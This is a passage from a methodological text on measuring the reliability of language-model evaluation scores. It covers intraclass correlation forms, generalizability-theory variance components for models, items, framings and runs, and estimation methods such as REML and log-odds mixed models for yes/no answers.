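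ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark (2022), in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, base the choice on the design and on how people will use the scores. They write about raters and subjects, but their four questions also apply to framings and models.

The choice of form depends partly on whether the models shared framings. If every model had its own prompts, the framings are nested within models, and only the one-way forms, ICC(1) and ICC(k), are possible. This happens when someone collects published scores from laboratories that each wrote their own prompt. If all models answered under the same framings, a one-way form discards information and usually gives too low a value.

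The choice between absolute agreement and consistency depends on whether people will use the scores as levels or as comparisons. Checking scores against a pass mark calls for absolute agreement, while ranking them or correlating them with another variable calls for consistency. For levels, ten Hove and colleagues add that the standard error of measurement may be more informative than any ICC. In the example, it is √(88 + 48) = 11.7 points for a single framing and 6.7 points for the average of three. A safety team with a pass mark of 60 can use these figures directly.

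Which form of the ICC to use depends on whether the final score will come from one framing or several. If the finished test will have only one framing, the single-score form is the right one, even if the study needed several framings to estimate the ICC.

If the models did not all answer under the same framings, some of the framing variance affects comparisons between them. Suppose each model's final score is an average over two framings. If all four models have the same two, consistency is 0.96. If A and B have framings 1 and 2 while C and D have framings 2 and 3, any difference in difficulty between framings 1 and 3 affects the comparison between the pairs. The formula of ten Hove and colleagues then counts one-sixth of the framing component as error, and consistency falls to 0.94. If the models have no framings in common, half of the component counts as error, and consistency is 0.91,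 the same as absolute agreement.

Koo and Li recommend a mixed model, with random targets and fixed raters, when the selected raters are the only ones of interest. Ten Hove and colleagues depart from this older advice in their guidelines. They think this condition is rarely if ever met in a reliability study, since another study could nearly always have used other raters. They add that if the raters really are the whole population, it is unclear what an ICC would generalize to.

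This argument is convincing for a random facet such as paraphrases. It is weaker for a fixed one such as polarity, since a test can easily include both "approve" and "oppose". But the evaluator must still decide what to generalize to. An evaluator who cares only about these two wordings can report the difference between them for each model, which is more useful than a coefficient. Messing similarly recommends that researchers report, alongside the estimate, how sensitive the result is to fixed choices such as temperature.

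No form of the ICC can make up for data in which the wrong condition was varied. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, point out that there is no universally correct definition of a replication, so investigators have to decide which conditions may change and then collect data in which those conditions vary. A high ICC across repeated runs of one framing does not show agreement across framings.

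### When the label is wrong

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, studied scores for explanations of a language model's internal features, patterns of activity that may correspond to concepts. One language model describes each feature in words, and another tests how well the description predicts when the feature is active. To find out whether the wording of the description mattered, the researchers scored each original description and three paraphrases of it. For one scoring method, called simulation, the ICC across wordings was 0.86 for features of the model Pythia-160M and 0.93 for those of Apertus-8B. For another, called fuzzing, it was only 0.24 and 0.27.

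The paper labels these coefficients ICC(2,1), but its appendix describes a "two-way mixed effects model" with fixed conditions. In Shrout and Fleiss, ICC(2,1) treats conditions as random, and the mixed model is ICC(3,1). If the software calculated absolute agreement, as the label implies, the numbers are right and only the appendix's description is wrong. If it calculated ICC(3,1), the numbers measure consistency, and absolute agreement would probably be lower. The first explanation seems more likely because the results table also uses the ICC(2,1) label.

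If the paraphrases were fixed conditions, the value of 0.86 would apply only to the four wordings the researchers scored. But they draw conclusions about robustness to surface wording in general, which requires treating the paraphrases as a sample from a larger set. The random form therefore suits their purpose better than the model they describe. In another experiment, each feature had its own random draws of example texts, so they correctly used ICC(1,1).

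A study can also correctly describe an ICC as both "mixed" and "absolute agreement". *Machine interpreting competitiveness* (2026), a study of simultaneous interpreting, reports ICC(A,1) from a mixed model, which is one of McGraw and Wong's extra forms. This would confuse readers only if the study had called it ICC(3,1).

Confusion also arises when researchers call every share of variance an ICC. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which studies what language models can report about their own computation, defines separate ICCs for the domain of a question, the object it concerns and the random seed. *Generics in science communication* (2026) gives one ICC for participants and another for the claims they judged. This usage is common in studies of clustered data, where an ICC shows how alike the members of a group are.

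In a study of reliability, however, calling a variance share an ICC can mislead. The framings in the four-model example account for 88 / 786.7 = 0.11 of the variance. A reader who sees "ICC for framing = 0.11" might think the framings hardly agree, but the low figure means that they shift the scores only a little. The figure is the expected correlation between the scores of two *different* models under the same framing. *Beyond the Null Effect* (2026), a study of early education, avoids some of this confusion by calling such figures "ICC-like" shares, though "variance share" would be clearer.

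### What to report

Three of the six coefficients for the four models round to 0.93: consistency for one framing, absolute agreement for the average of three, and the one-way form for the average of three. "ICC = 0.93" is therefore not enough for a reader to know what the evaluator found. A usable report states:

- **The object of measurement.** The ICCs of van der Ben and colleagues compare features within a model, so they do not show whether rewording would change a comparison between models.
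- **The form.** This includes the choice between consistency and absolute agreement, and whether the framings count as random or fixed. A formula or the exact software command removes any doubt about the label.
- **Single or averaged scores.** If the final test will use a different number of framings from the study, readers need both figures.
- **The number of models and variants, and what went into each score.** *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) warns that an ICC can depend on the size of the dataset if researchers calculate it from dataset averages. With 500 dilemmas instead of 50, the part of the residual caused by chance in individual answers would shrink to a tenth, and the ICC would rise although neither the models nor the framings had changed.
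- **A confidence interval.** By the formulas in the Stata manual, the 95% interval for the example is 0.64 to 0.995 for consistency and 0.24 to 0.99 for absolute agreement. The second is wider because three framings reveal little about how much framings in general differ. Real studies can be just as uncertain. In *Machine interpreting competitiveness*, two raters scored the language quality of five outputs, and the ICC of 0.93 had an interval from 0.27 to 0.99.

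ten Hove and colleagues also ask researchers to publish all the variance components. From 650.7, 88 and 48, a reader who needs a different form can calculate it without repeating the study.

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), a study of AI judges that grade written answers, follows most of this advice. It names ICC(2,1), prints the formula, shows how to get the components from the same mean squares, and explains that a benchmark needs judges to give the same score, not merely the same ranking. It also leaves out two sets of answers that were trivially easy to tell apart and would have raised the coefficient. It computes its intervals by repeatedly resampling whole questions and recalculating the ICC, because grades for answers to the same question are not independent. Evaluators who compare framings could likewise resample whole dilemmas, keeping each dilemma's answers under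 all framings together.

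## The variance components that generalizability theory separates

The four-model example in the previous section divided the variation in scores among models, framings and a residual. That residual of 48 combined several effects. A framing may suit one model better than another, a model may have trouble with one dilemma under one framing, and a model may answer differently when asked again. The analysis also ignored differences between dilemmas, because every score was an average over the same 50. Generalizability theory handles any number of facets and assigns each of these effects a separate variance component.

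Psychologists were applying analysis of variance to measurement by the 1930s and 1940s, as Lee and Harris recount. The theory they inherited described a score as a true score plus a single, undivided error. In *Theory of Generalizability*, Cronbach, Rajaratnam and Gleser (1963) asked how well one observation represents a universe of observations. They concluded that, with random sampling from this universe, the intraclass correlation is an approximate lower bound for the coefficient that measures this. Most researchers date the theory from a later book by Cronbach, Gleser and colleagues (1972), *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*, although Brennan and Liao (2020), in *Generalizability Theory References*, trace its contents mainly to research from the 1960s. Brennan's *Generalizability Theory* (2001) became a widely cited textbook.

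Cronbach and colleagues, quoted in *Generalizability Theory* (Shavelson and Webb, 1981), call the score behind a decision "only one of many scores that might serve the same purpose". A decision-maker would ideally have the average of all acceptable scores, which Cronbach and colleagues call the *universe score*. A language model's universe score is its average score over every item, framing and run that the evaluator would accept. Evaluators who accept different wordings therefore estimate different universe scores for the same model.

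A *G-study* (generalizability study) estimates the variance components from data in which the facets vary. A *D-study* (decision study) then uses these estimates to predict the reliability of a planned test, which may have more items or fewer framings than the G-study.

### The full model

Let X be the score of one answer, given by model m to item i under framing f on run r. The theory writes it as a sum:

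X = μ + m + i + f + mi + mf + if + mif + e

Here μ is the overall mean. The terms m, i and f are *main effects*, the amounts by which a model, an item or a framing raises or lowers scores on average. The terms with two or three letters are interactions, and e is run noise. Because the effects are uncorrelated, their variances add up to the total variance of a single answer.

The variance components in the table below are invented, but they fit the four-model example. Each answer scores 100 if it favours reporting the mistake and 0 otherwise. With a mean of 50, the total variance is 2,500.

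| Component | Size | Example | What it harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, σ²(m) | 640 | D favours reporting more often than A over all dilemmas and framings | Nothing, because it is the signal |
| Item, σ²(i) | 209 | All models are readier to report a fatal mistake than a harmless one | Level only |
| Framing, σ²(f) | 86 | All models favour reporting more often when they choose between two actions | Level only |
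| Model × item, σ²(mi) | 535 | B, unlike the others, is reluctant to report a friend | Comparisons and level |
| Model × framing, σ²(mf) | 30 | B tends to answer "yes", so an oppose question lowers its score more than the others' | Comparisons and level |
| Item × framing, σ²(if) | 100 | Asking for advice makes all models more lenient towards the nurse, but not towards a bicycle thief | Level only |
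| Model × item × framing, σ²(mif) | 300 | C changes its mind about the nurse, and only about the nurse, when asked for advice | Comparisons and level |
| Run noise, σ²(e) | 600 | C gives different answers to exactly the same prompt | Comparisons and level |

If every model gets the same items and framings, all models share the item, framing and item-by-framing components, so these components add error to the models' absolute scores but not to comparisons between models.

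Every variance component that involves the model, except the model's main effect, makes comparisons between models less reliable. Brennan describes such an interaction as the extent to which test takers' rank order changes from one essay prompt to another, but warns that this description is only approximate. An interaction can also widen or narrow the gaps between models without changing their order, as the framings did in the four-model example.

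The largest interaction in the table is between models and items. Stanford AIMS Lab counts memorization of a particular question as part of this interaction, because a model that has memorized a question does better on it than its general ability would predict. The evaluator may care a great deal about this effect, but it is of little use for predicting how the model would do on other items.

Run noise has no interactions of its own because the first run of one prompt has nothing in common with the first run of another. But if the evaluator does all the first runs in January and all the second runs in June, after the companies have updated their models, the date becomes a facet with a main effect and interactions.

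With one run per prompt, the last two components in the table merge into a single figure of 900. An evaluator who attributed all of it to sensitivity to framing would overstate the three-way interaction threefold. Repeated runs separate the two components, but only if the model produces a new answer each time. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) studied language models that score other models' answers as judges. At first, run noise appeared to be zero because the service that passed on the requests had stored earlier replies and returned them again, making 99.8% of the repeated measurements exact copies.

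People who test humans have the same difficulty, since few can test anyone twice. Brennan (2000), in *Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory*, reviews studies in which students repeated practical science tasks on different occasions. The students' ranking by average score across tasks stayed much the same, but their ranking on any single task changed a good deal. The interaction of student, task and occasion was usually much larger than that of student and task. With only one occasion, researchers would have attributed some of this instability to the tasks.

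### Eρ² and Φ

Averaging reduces each component according to how many conditions it averages over. If a test has n(i) items, n(f) framings and n(r) runs of each prompt, and all models share the items and framings, the error in comparisons between models has the variance

σ²(δ) = σ²(mi)/n(i) + σ²(mf)/n(f) + σ²(mif)/(n(i)n(f)) + σ²(e)/(n(i)n(f)n(r))

This is the *relative error variance*. The *absolute error variance* applies to the level of a score, and adds the three components that all models share:

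σ²(Δ) = σ²(δ) + σ²(i)/n(i) + σ²(f)/n(f) + σ²(if)/(n(i)n(f))

Each has its own coefficient. The *generalizability coefficient* measures reliability for comparing models, and the *dependability coefficient* measures reliability for the level of a score:

Eρ² = σ²(m) / (σ²(m) + σ²(δ))

Φ = σ²(m) / (σ²(m) + σ²(Δ))

For 50 items, three framings and one run, the relative error variance is 10.7 + 10 + 2 + 4 = 26.7. The shared effects add 4.2 + 28.7 + 0.7, which brings the absolute error variance to about 60.2. So Eρ² is 640/666.7 = 0.96 and Φ is 640/700.2 = 0.91. Φ can never be larger than Eρ², because its error term includes all of the relative error variance plus the variance from the shared effects.

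With framings as the only facet, the formulas reduce to

Eρ² = σ²(m) / (σ²(m) + σ²(mf,e)/n(f))

Φ = σ²(m) / (σ²(m) + σ²(f)/n(f) + σ²(mf,e)/n(f))

where σ²(mf,e) is the residual, an interaction mixed with noise. These are the consistency and absolute-agreement ICCs of the previous section. With n(f) = 1 they apply to a score from a single framing, and with larger numbers they apply to averages.

The full model also separates the interaction of models and items, which the one-facet ICC counted as a real difference between models. All three framings used the same 50 dilemmas, so a model that happened to do well on those dilemmas did well under every framing. The ICC's model component of 650.7 therefore consists of 640 from the models and 535/50 = 10.7 from the interaction. If the 50 dilemmas are treated as a sample from a wider set, the 10.7 counts as error. For one framing, Eρ² is then 0.92,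 compared with a consistency of 0.93, and Φ is 0.81, compared with an absolute agreement of 0.83.

The difference is small here because 50 items average out most of the luck, but it can be much larger with a single task. Brennan uses data from a California science assessment in which students rotated through tasks at five stations, such as testing lake water to find out why fish were dying. Three raters scored every student at every station from 0 to 4. The variance components were 0.298 for students, 0.493 for the student-by-task interaction, zero for the student-by-rater interaction, and 0.148 for the residual.

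For the average over five tasks and three raters, Eρ² was 0.73 and Φ was 0.70. If two raters scored a single task, Brennan's components imply that their scores would correlate at about (0.298 + 0.493)/0.939 = 0.84. But the reliability of one rater's score on one task, as a measure of how well students do such tasks in general, is only 0.298/0.939 = 0.32. The raters agree closely about how well each student did this task, but their scores are a poor guide to how the student would do on the next one.

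Repeated runs of one prompt can mislead in the same way. With the components in the table, the expected correlation across models between two runs of one dilemma under one framing is (640 + 535 + 30 + 300)/2,105 = 0.71. But when a single answer is used to measure a model's general tendency, its Eρ² is 640/2,105 = 0.30.

Generalizability coefficients, like ICCs, need to be named carefully. Early in its chapter, Stanford AIMS Lab defines the generalizability coefficient as the variance between models divided by the total variance, which includes the variance between items. By the standard definitions, that ratio is Φ for a one-item test. The chapter's later formula for planning a test includes only relative error and matches Eρ². A reader who compared figures from the two formulas could mistake a change in definition for a change in reliability.

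### Shared framings and separate paraphrases

Adding items does not reduce the error from a shared framing. In the formula for relative error, this error is σ²(mf)/n(f), the only term that does not contain the number of items.

Paraphrases that belong to individual items behave differently. Write p:i for a paraphrase nested within an item. The interaction of the model with the wording of one item then contributes

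σ²(m,p:i)/(n(i)n(p))

where n(p) is the number of paraphrases of each item. More items reduce this error even if each has only one paraphrase.

A D-study can predict the results of a nested design from a crossed G-study. Brennan illustrates this with an invented writing exam in which two raters score three essays by each student. If the same two raters score everything, the interaction of students and raters contributes 0.04/2 = 0.02 to the error, however many essays there are. If each essay topic has its own pair of raters, that interaction merges with the residual, and their sum is divided by the number of topics as well as the number of raters per topic. Together they contribute (0.04 + 0.12)/6 = 0.027, compared with 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.04 in the crossed design. Eρ² rises from 0.74 to 0.76 with no more scoring.

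The same calculation works for wordings. The table compares tests that use one framing for all the dilemmas with tests where the evaluator draws a new framing for each dilemma from a large pool. All models get the same prompts, once each. The standard error is the square root of the relative error variance.

| Dilemmas | Framings | Answers per model | Standard error for comparisons | Eρ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
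| 50 | One, shared by all dilemmas | 50 | 7.7 points | 0.92 |
| 5,000 | One, shared by all dilemmas | 5,000 | 5.5 points | 0.95 |
| 50 | Three, shared by all dilemmas | 150 | 5.2 points | 0.96 |
| 50 | A new one for each dilemma | 50 | 5.4 points | 0.96 |
| 5,000 | A new one for each dilemma | 5,000 | 0.5 points | Over 0.99 |

If all the dilemmas share one framing, using a hundred times as many lowers the standard error only from 7.7 to 5.5 points. Drawing a new framing for each of the original 50 dilemmas lowers it to slightly below 5.5 without requiring more answers.

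The nested design, however, cannot isolate the effect of any particular framing. Brennan recommends a crossed design for the G-study where possible, because its components can predict the results of both crossed and nested tests, while those from a nested G-study cannot predict the results of a crossed test. An evaluator could follow this advice by first crossing a modest number of dilemmas with all the framings, then using separate wordings for each dilemma in the full test.

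Many tests need both kinds of term. If all the prompts share an instruction and each dilemma also has its own paraphrases, the error includes σ²(mf)/n(f) for the instruction and σ²(m,p:i)/(n(i)n(p)) for the paraphrases. With a few hundred items, the instruction term may be nearly all of the remaining error.

The Spearman–Brown formula from the previous section ignores this because it assumes that adding conditions reduces the whole error. For Brennan's crossed writing exam, it predicts that doubling the number of essays would raise reliability from 0.74 to 0.85. The variance components give 0.82, because the same two raters would score the extra essays, so the rater error common to all the essays would stay at 0.02.

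Shavelson and Webb report a real dataset in which a shared condition mattered much more. Two interviewers each spoke to 20 survivors of a disaster, and two raters then scored the survivors' anxiety from the interviews. The variance component for real differences between survivors was 1.84. The component for the interaction of survivors and interviewers was almost as large, at 1.82, so the material the raters scored depended heavily on who had asked the questions. Reliability was 0.56 with two interviewers and two raters. With only one interviewer, these components imply a reliability of 1.84/(1.84 + 1.82) = 0.50, even with an unlimited number of raters.

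Anand found a similar limit in tests of language models, using 350,000 scores from model judges. Each judge scored every item, so a judge's preference for a certain system's style affected that system's scores throughout the test, as a shared framing would. On questions from MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, Eρ² for a single judge drawn from a panel of nine could not exceed 0.60, however many items were used. That panel included a deliberately weak judge and an outdated one, and limiting it to six current models raised the ceiling to 0.80. The ceiling therefore depends on which judges the evaluator would accept, and the same must be true of framings.

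### Choosing the object of measurement

So far, the models have been the object of measurement. But someone who writes ethics tests may want to know which dilemmas attract the most support for reporting. The items are then the object, and the models are a facet. The variance components stay the same, but they change places in the formula:

Eρ² for items = σ²(i) / (σ²(i) + σ²(mi)/n(m) + σ²(if)/n(f) + σ²(mif)/(n(m)n(f)) + σ²(e)/(n(m)n(f)n(r)))

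With four models, three framings and one run, this is 209/(209 + 133.8 + 33.3 + 25 + 50) = 0.46, whereas the same answers give a reliability of 0.96 for comparing models. Adding dilemmas would not raise the reliability for comparing dilemmas, but using forty models instead of four would raise it to 0.79. The item-by-framing interaction, which did not count as error when comparing models, does here because it changes the differences between dilemmas.

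Shavelson and Webb credit the idea that any facet can become the object of measurement to Cardinet, Tourneur and Allal, who called it the principle of symmetry. Cronbach and his co-authors had concentrated on measuring differences between people. Cardinet and his colleagues pointed out that educational researchers may instead want to compare test questions, teaching methods or schools, in which case differences between pupils are a source of error.

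Personas are another possible object of measurement. Researchers who use language models to simulate survey respondents want different personas to give different answers. Suppose that several models play the same personas, and that scores averaged over items and framings have a variance of 40 between models, 120 between personas and 60 for their interaction and noise. With five personas, the reliability for comparing models is 40/(40 + 60/5) = 0.77. With four models, the reliability for comparing personas is 120/(120 + 60/4) = 0.89. With only one model, the reliability for comparing personas beyond that model is 120/(120 + 60) = 0.67. Researchers cannot estimate this reliability from that model's answers alone, because every answer includes the model's own way of playing each persona.

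Anand distinguishes two lines of research by their object of measurement. Messing and, in a separate study, Song and colleagues take the item as the object. This suits annotation, where a model labels thousands of comments or essays and researchers want to tell the texts apart. Anand takes the system as the object, which suits a leaderboard. A wording that makes a model rate every comment as slightly more hostile doesn't harm a ranking of the comments, but it can distort a comparison with another model that reacts differently. A high coefficient from an annotation study therefore doesn't show that a leaderboard is reliable.

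The variance components also depend on what counts as a system. Anand's 42 systems are 14 models, each with three prompt configurations. If one configuration makes a model perform better, the analysis counts the improvement as a real difference between systems. That is right for a developer choosing a complete product. Someone who wants to know which model is best whatever the prompt should treat the configurations as a facet, which turns some of the signal into error.

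Researchers can also divide the variance of a model's error, rather than its score, into components. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 language models rate transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons on seven aspects of teaching, using several kinds of prompt. They calculated the error of each rating as the squared difference between the model's score and a measure of how much the teacher's pupils had learned, with both on a standardized scale. They estimated how much of the variation in this error came from models, prompts, aspects of teaching, transcripts and their interactions. The choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15% of the variation.

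The models agreed with one another more than with human experts, and their ratings were often negatively related to what pupils learned, so the 15% is not evidence that the ratings were good. Because models and prompts accounted for a small share of the variance, replacing either would have done little to fix the problem.

### Random and fixed facets

Treating a facet as fixed also moves variance from error to signal. Brennan imagines a second investigator who has the same variance components for the writing exam but will always use the same three essay topics. How well a student writes on those topics is now part of what the exam is meant to measure, so the interaction of students and topics counts as signal instead of error. Eρ² rises from 0.74 to 0.88, but the investigator can no longer draw conclusions about other topics.

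For a test of 50 dilemmas under one framing, the same step raises Eρ² from 0.92 to (640 + 30)/698.7 = 0.96. A company whose product will always use that framing can report the higher figure. At least one facet must be free to vary, because treating every facet as fixed would make the error zero by definition, which Brennan calls nonsensical.

Researchers make an error when they treat a facet as fixed in their calculations but as random in their conclusions. Herbert Clark described this error in a 1973 paper on the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". Suppose an experiment tests whether people read nouns faster than verbs, using 20 nouns, 20 verbs and many readers. Researchers usually tested whether such a difference would hold for other readers, but not whether it would hold for other words. The 20 nouns might happen to be more familiar than the 20 verbs. With enough readers, the resulting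 difference in reading speed becomes statistically significant, and the researchers draw a conclusion about nouns and verbs in general from a difference they have shown only for these 40 words.

Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments of this kind to see how often the tests found an effect that did not exist. In extreme cases, tests that allowed for variation only between readers, or only between words, gave false positives at least ten times as often as intended, which would be at least half the time if the intended rate was 5%.

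To deal with this, a single analysis has to treat both participants and stimuli as random. Some researchers thought they could instead run the two tests separately and require both to be significant. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, which found the same problem in brain-imaging studies, explains that this does not keep false positives at the intended rate.

Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999), in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, agreed that Clark's critique had profoundly changed how psychologists analysed their data, but thought that many had misunderstood it. Summarising their argument, Schuurman (2011) notes that experimenters often match the words in the two conditions for properties that affect reading, or rotate the same words through both. The usual test over participants is then much less biased, and may be sufficient if the matching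 is careful.

This defence applies only partly to language models. Giving every model the same dilemmas keeps differences in dilemma difficulty from affecting the comparison, but it does not remove the model-by-item interaction, which in the invented example was more than twice as large as the item component. Likewise, testing every model under one shared instruction removes the instruction's average effect, but not the advantage it gives some models.

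Yarkoni, in *The generalizability crisis*, extended Clark's complaint to all of psychology. Psychologists routinely treat participants as a random sample, but few do the same for the stimuli, tasks or research sites they also want to generalize over. Yarkoni argues that this can greatly inflate false positives, and that sweeping verbal conclusions often have little connection with the statistics meant to support them. *Concerns About Theorizing, Relevance, Generalizability, and Methodology Across Two Crises* quotes Epstein, who had already doubted during psychology's earlier crisis that even replicable results would hold "across minor variations in stimulus conditions". An evaluator who calculates a confidence interval over items from one prompt, and then writes that a model "is honest", makes the mistake Yarkoni describes.

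The journal that published Yarkoni's paper also published 38 commentaries on it. In one, *There Is No Generalizability Crisis*, Lakens, Uygun Tunç and Tunç object that nobody can define the universe of all possible ways to measure a psychological concept, so nobody can sample from it. In another, *Random Effects Won't Solve the Problem of Generalizability*, Bear and Phillips argue that the variation that matters is often systematic, and that it is inappropriate to treat such variation as random.

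Jane Loevinger made an objection like the first one against psychological testing in 1965. She argued that experts select test questions rather than drawing them at random, and that nobody can sample a population that could not be catalogued even in principle. Shavelson and Webb answer with exchangeability, the assumption introduced earlier for paraphrases. A facet can count as random if the conditions in the study could just as well have been others from the intended set. An evaluator therefore needs only a way to decide whether a given paraphrase would have been acceptable, not a list of all good paraphrases. This answer seems sufficient for paraphrases of one question, but it is much weaker for a claim about honesty in general, because people disagree about which tests would measure honesty.

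Bear and Phillips's objection is harder to answer for framings. Approve and oppose form a fixed facet, so a variance calculated from them would describe a population of framings that doesn't exist. The calculations in this section treated approval, advice and a choice between actions as a sample from the many ways to ask about a dilemma. This is reasonable only if the evaluator would have accepted other ways just as readily.

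Evaluators with a fixed facet can average over its conditions or analyse each one separately. Shavelson and Webb give the example of a study in which researchers observed teachers in reading and mathematics lessons and averaged the results. Teachers behave quite differently in the two subjects, so the average may have distorted what the observers saw, although a head teacher interested in a teacher's general behaviour might still want it. Shavelson and Webb suggest reporting the variance components and coefficients for each condition and for the average, so readers can use whichever suits their decision.

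Averaging the scores from approve and oppose questions is useful because it cancels a habit of answering "yes", but an average across roles can be misleading. If a model favours reporting the nurse in 90% of runs when it plays the ward manager and in 30% when it plays the nurse's friend, the average of 60% describes neither situation, so the separate scores are the result to report.

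## Estimating the components from yes/no answers, few variants and few models

The previous section used invented variance components. An evaluator has to estimate them, usually from yes/no answers, a handful of framings and perhaps half a dozen models. With so little data, two competent analysts can get quite different estimates from the same answers.

### Mean squares, likelihood and priors

Computing the mean squares in the four-model example takes only arithmetic, which suited Anand, who had to repeat the analysis hundreds of times. But the simple formulas work only if every model answered every item under every framing.

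*Restricted maximum likelihood* (REML) finds the components that make the observed scores most probable, after allowing for the means that the analysis also has to estimate. On a complete table, it gives the same estimates as the mean-squares method unless one of that method's estimates is negative. It also works on tables with gaps. *DEPART* (2026), a study of how language models' accuracy differs between languages, often had only one trial for a combination of language and benchmark. It used a mixed model, the kind of model that REML fits, partly because such models pull estimates based on little data towards the average.

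A Bayesian analysis starts with a *prior*, a distribution of plausible values for each component, and updates it with the data. The result is a range of values for each component, with probabilities attached. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, used this method to analyze 29,923 task attempts by AI agents, each scored pass or fail. Each agent combined one of 54 models with one of 13 scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools), and most of the possible combinations were missing.

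The methods differ most when an estimate would be negative. Suppose the three framings in the four-model example had averaged 49, 50 and 51 instead of 40, 50 and 60, with the same residuals. The mean square for framings would be 4, and the estimated framing component would be (4 − 48)/4 = −11. A true variance can't be negative, but the estimate is negative here because the framings differed less than noise alone would usually make them differ.

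- **Mean squares** give −11. Anand reports such values as zero in tables of variance shares but keeps the negative number when calculating error, since always rounding up would inflate the error on average.
- **REML** considers only values of zero or more, so it gives zero. It then treats the small differences between framings as noise, which lowers the residual from 48 to 296/8 = 37.
- **A Bayesian model** gives a distribution concentrated near zero, with a tail of larger values. With only three framings, the length of that tail depends heavily on the prior.

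An estimate of zero does not prove that an effect is absent. In a series of non-Bayesian refits by Hardy and colleagues, the interaction between tasks and models averaged 0.3% of the variance and was sometimes zero. In their main Bayesian model, it was about 4%.

In R, a free statistics program, the *lme4* package fits mixed models by REML. With one answer per row, the formula for the full model of the previous section is:

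```
lmer(score ~ 1 + (1|model) + (1|item) + (1|framing)
     + (1|model:item) + (1|model:framing) + (1|item:framing)
     + (1|model:item:framing), data = answers)
```

Each term in brackets is one random component, and the residual is run noise. A fixed facet such as polarity goes outside the brackets, as in `score ~ 1 + polarity`. If each item has its own paraphrases, the term should be `(1|item:paraphrase)`, because `(1|paraphrase)` would treat every item's third paraphrase as the same paraphrase.

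### Why one run per prompt is not enough

Suppose model C favours reporting the nurse when asked whether it approves, but not when asked for advice. The framing may have changed C's answer, or C may favour reporting in half of its runs under either framing and the two answers differed by chance. One run of each prompt can't distinguish these explanations, because the scores are 1 and 0 either way. Ten runs of each would give totals of 10 and 0 if the framing determines the answer, and about 5 and 5 if the difference was chance.

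A second run of each prompt makes it possible to separate the three-way interaction from run noise. With the invented components of 300 for the interaction and 600 for run noise, the interaction mean square estimates 600 + 2 × 300 = 1,200, and the mean square between runs of the same prompt estimates 600. Subtracting 600 from 1,200 and dividing by two gives the interaction component, 300. With one run, there is only one mean square for both components, and no method can separate them. The *lmer* command then stops with an error if the formula still contains the three-way term.

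Repeated runs separate interactions from noise only if the formula includes the interactions. In *Machine individuality* (2026), language models rated words on 14 scales. The study repeated the ratings and included a word-by-model term, which separated each model's distinctive ratings of particular words from noise. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (2026) also repeated its prompts but included only main effects. It rightly warns against treating its residual as pure repeat noise, because the residual also contains the interactions.

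Setting the temperature to zero hides a model's uncertainty without removing it, as Messing explains, because the model then always takes the most probable piece of text. If a model's probability of answering "yes" is 51% under one framing and 49% under another, at temperature zero it always answers "yes" to the first and "no" to the second, so a trivial difference looks like a complete reversal with no run noise. That result is useful for a product that will run at temperature zero, but it greatly exaggerates the framing's effect on the model's probabilities. Some noise may also remain at temperature zero. Messing cites work by Yuan and colleagues in which computing infrastructure alone produced standard deviations of up to nine percentage points in accuracy at that setting.

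Stored replies, like those that made up 99.8% of Anand's repeated measurements, are harder to notice. They make the estimated run noise zero, so an evaluator would conclude that more runs were pointless. With the invented components, however, ten real runs would reduce the combined variance of interaction and noise from 900 to 300 + 600/10 = 360. Anand found the fault because the log held an identifier for every response, and the copies shared identifiers. Evaluators can switch off caching and check the identifiers before they estimate anything.

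### The noise in a yes/no answer

Some noise is unavoidable when a score can only be 0 or 1. Let p be the probability that a model favours reporting when it answers a certain prompt. Its average score on that prompt is p. A score of 1 is 1 − p away from the average and occurs with probability p, while a score of 0 is p away and occurs with probability 1 − p. The variance is therefore

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)[(1 − p) + p] = p(1 − p)

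The quantity p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5, 0.09 when p is 0.9, and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. The run-noise component is the average of p(1 − p) over all the prompts. On a scale from 0 to 100 this component is 10,000 times larger, so the invented run noise of 600 corresponds to p(1 − p) = 0.06. A model would produce that much noise if it gave its usual answer to each prompt about 94% of the time.

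The formula also shows how loose Romanou and colleagues' upper bound on the effect of wording can be. Wording would have no effect on a model that had a 90% chance of answering each question correctly, however it was worded. But with ten wordings and one run of each, about 90% of the variance would still lie between wordings of the same question, and this is the share that Romanou and colleagues measure.

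### Percentages and log-odds

Because p(1 − p) depends on p, a framing that moves scores closer to 0 or 100% also reduces the noise. Statisticians therefore often analyse yes/no answers with a *generalized linear mixed model* (GLMM), which adds effects on the scale of *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% has about 1, and 98% has about 4. In R the command becomes `glmer`, with `family = binomial` added.

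The log-odds scale needs its own term for noise. One can picture each answer as a hidden number, equal to the log-odds plus random noise, that produces a "yes" when it is above zero. The noise follows a standard logistic distribution, which has a variance of π²/3, or about 3.29. This variance follows from the choice of distribution and is not estimated from the data.

In this invented case, half of the models are more likely than the rest to answer in favour of reporting, and all 100 items are equally difficult. Framing 2 raises every model's log-odds by 3.

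| | Framing 1 | Framing 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of the two groups | 1 and −1 | 4 and 2 |
| Answers that favour reporting | 73% and 27% | 98% and 88% |
| Reliability of a 100-item score, log-odds scale | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Reliability of a 100-item score, observed scale | 0.96 | 0.81 |

The variance between models on the log-odds scale is 1 under both framings, so reliability on that scale is 1/(1 + 3.29/100) = 0.97. On the observed scale, the variance between models under framing 1 is 0.0534 and the average p(1 − p) is 0.197, so reliability is 0.0534/(0.0534 + 0.197/100) = 0.96. Under framing 2, the variance between models is only 0.00256 and the average p(1 − p) is 0.0613, so reliability is 0.00256/(0.00256 + 0.0613/100) = 0.81.

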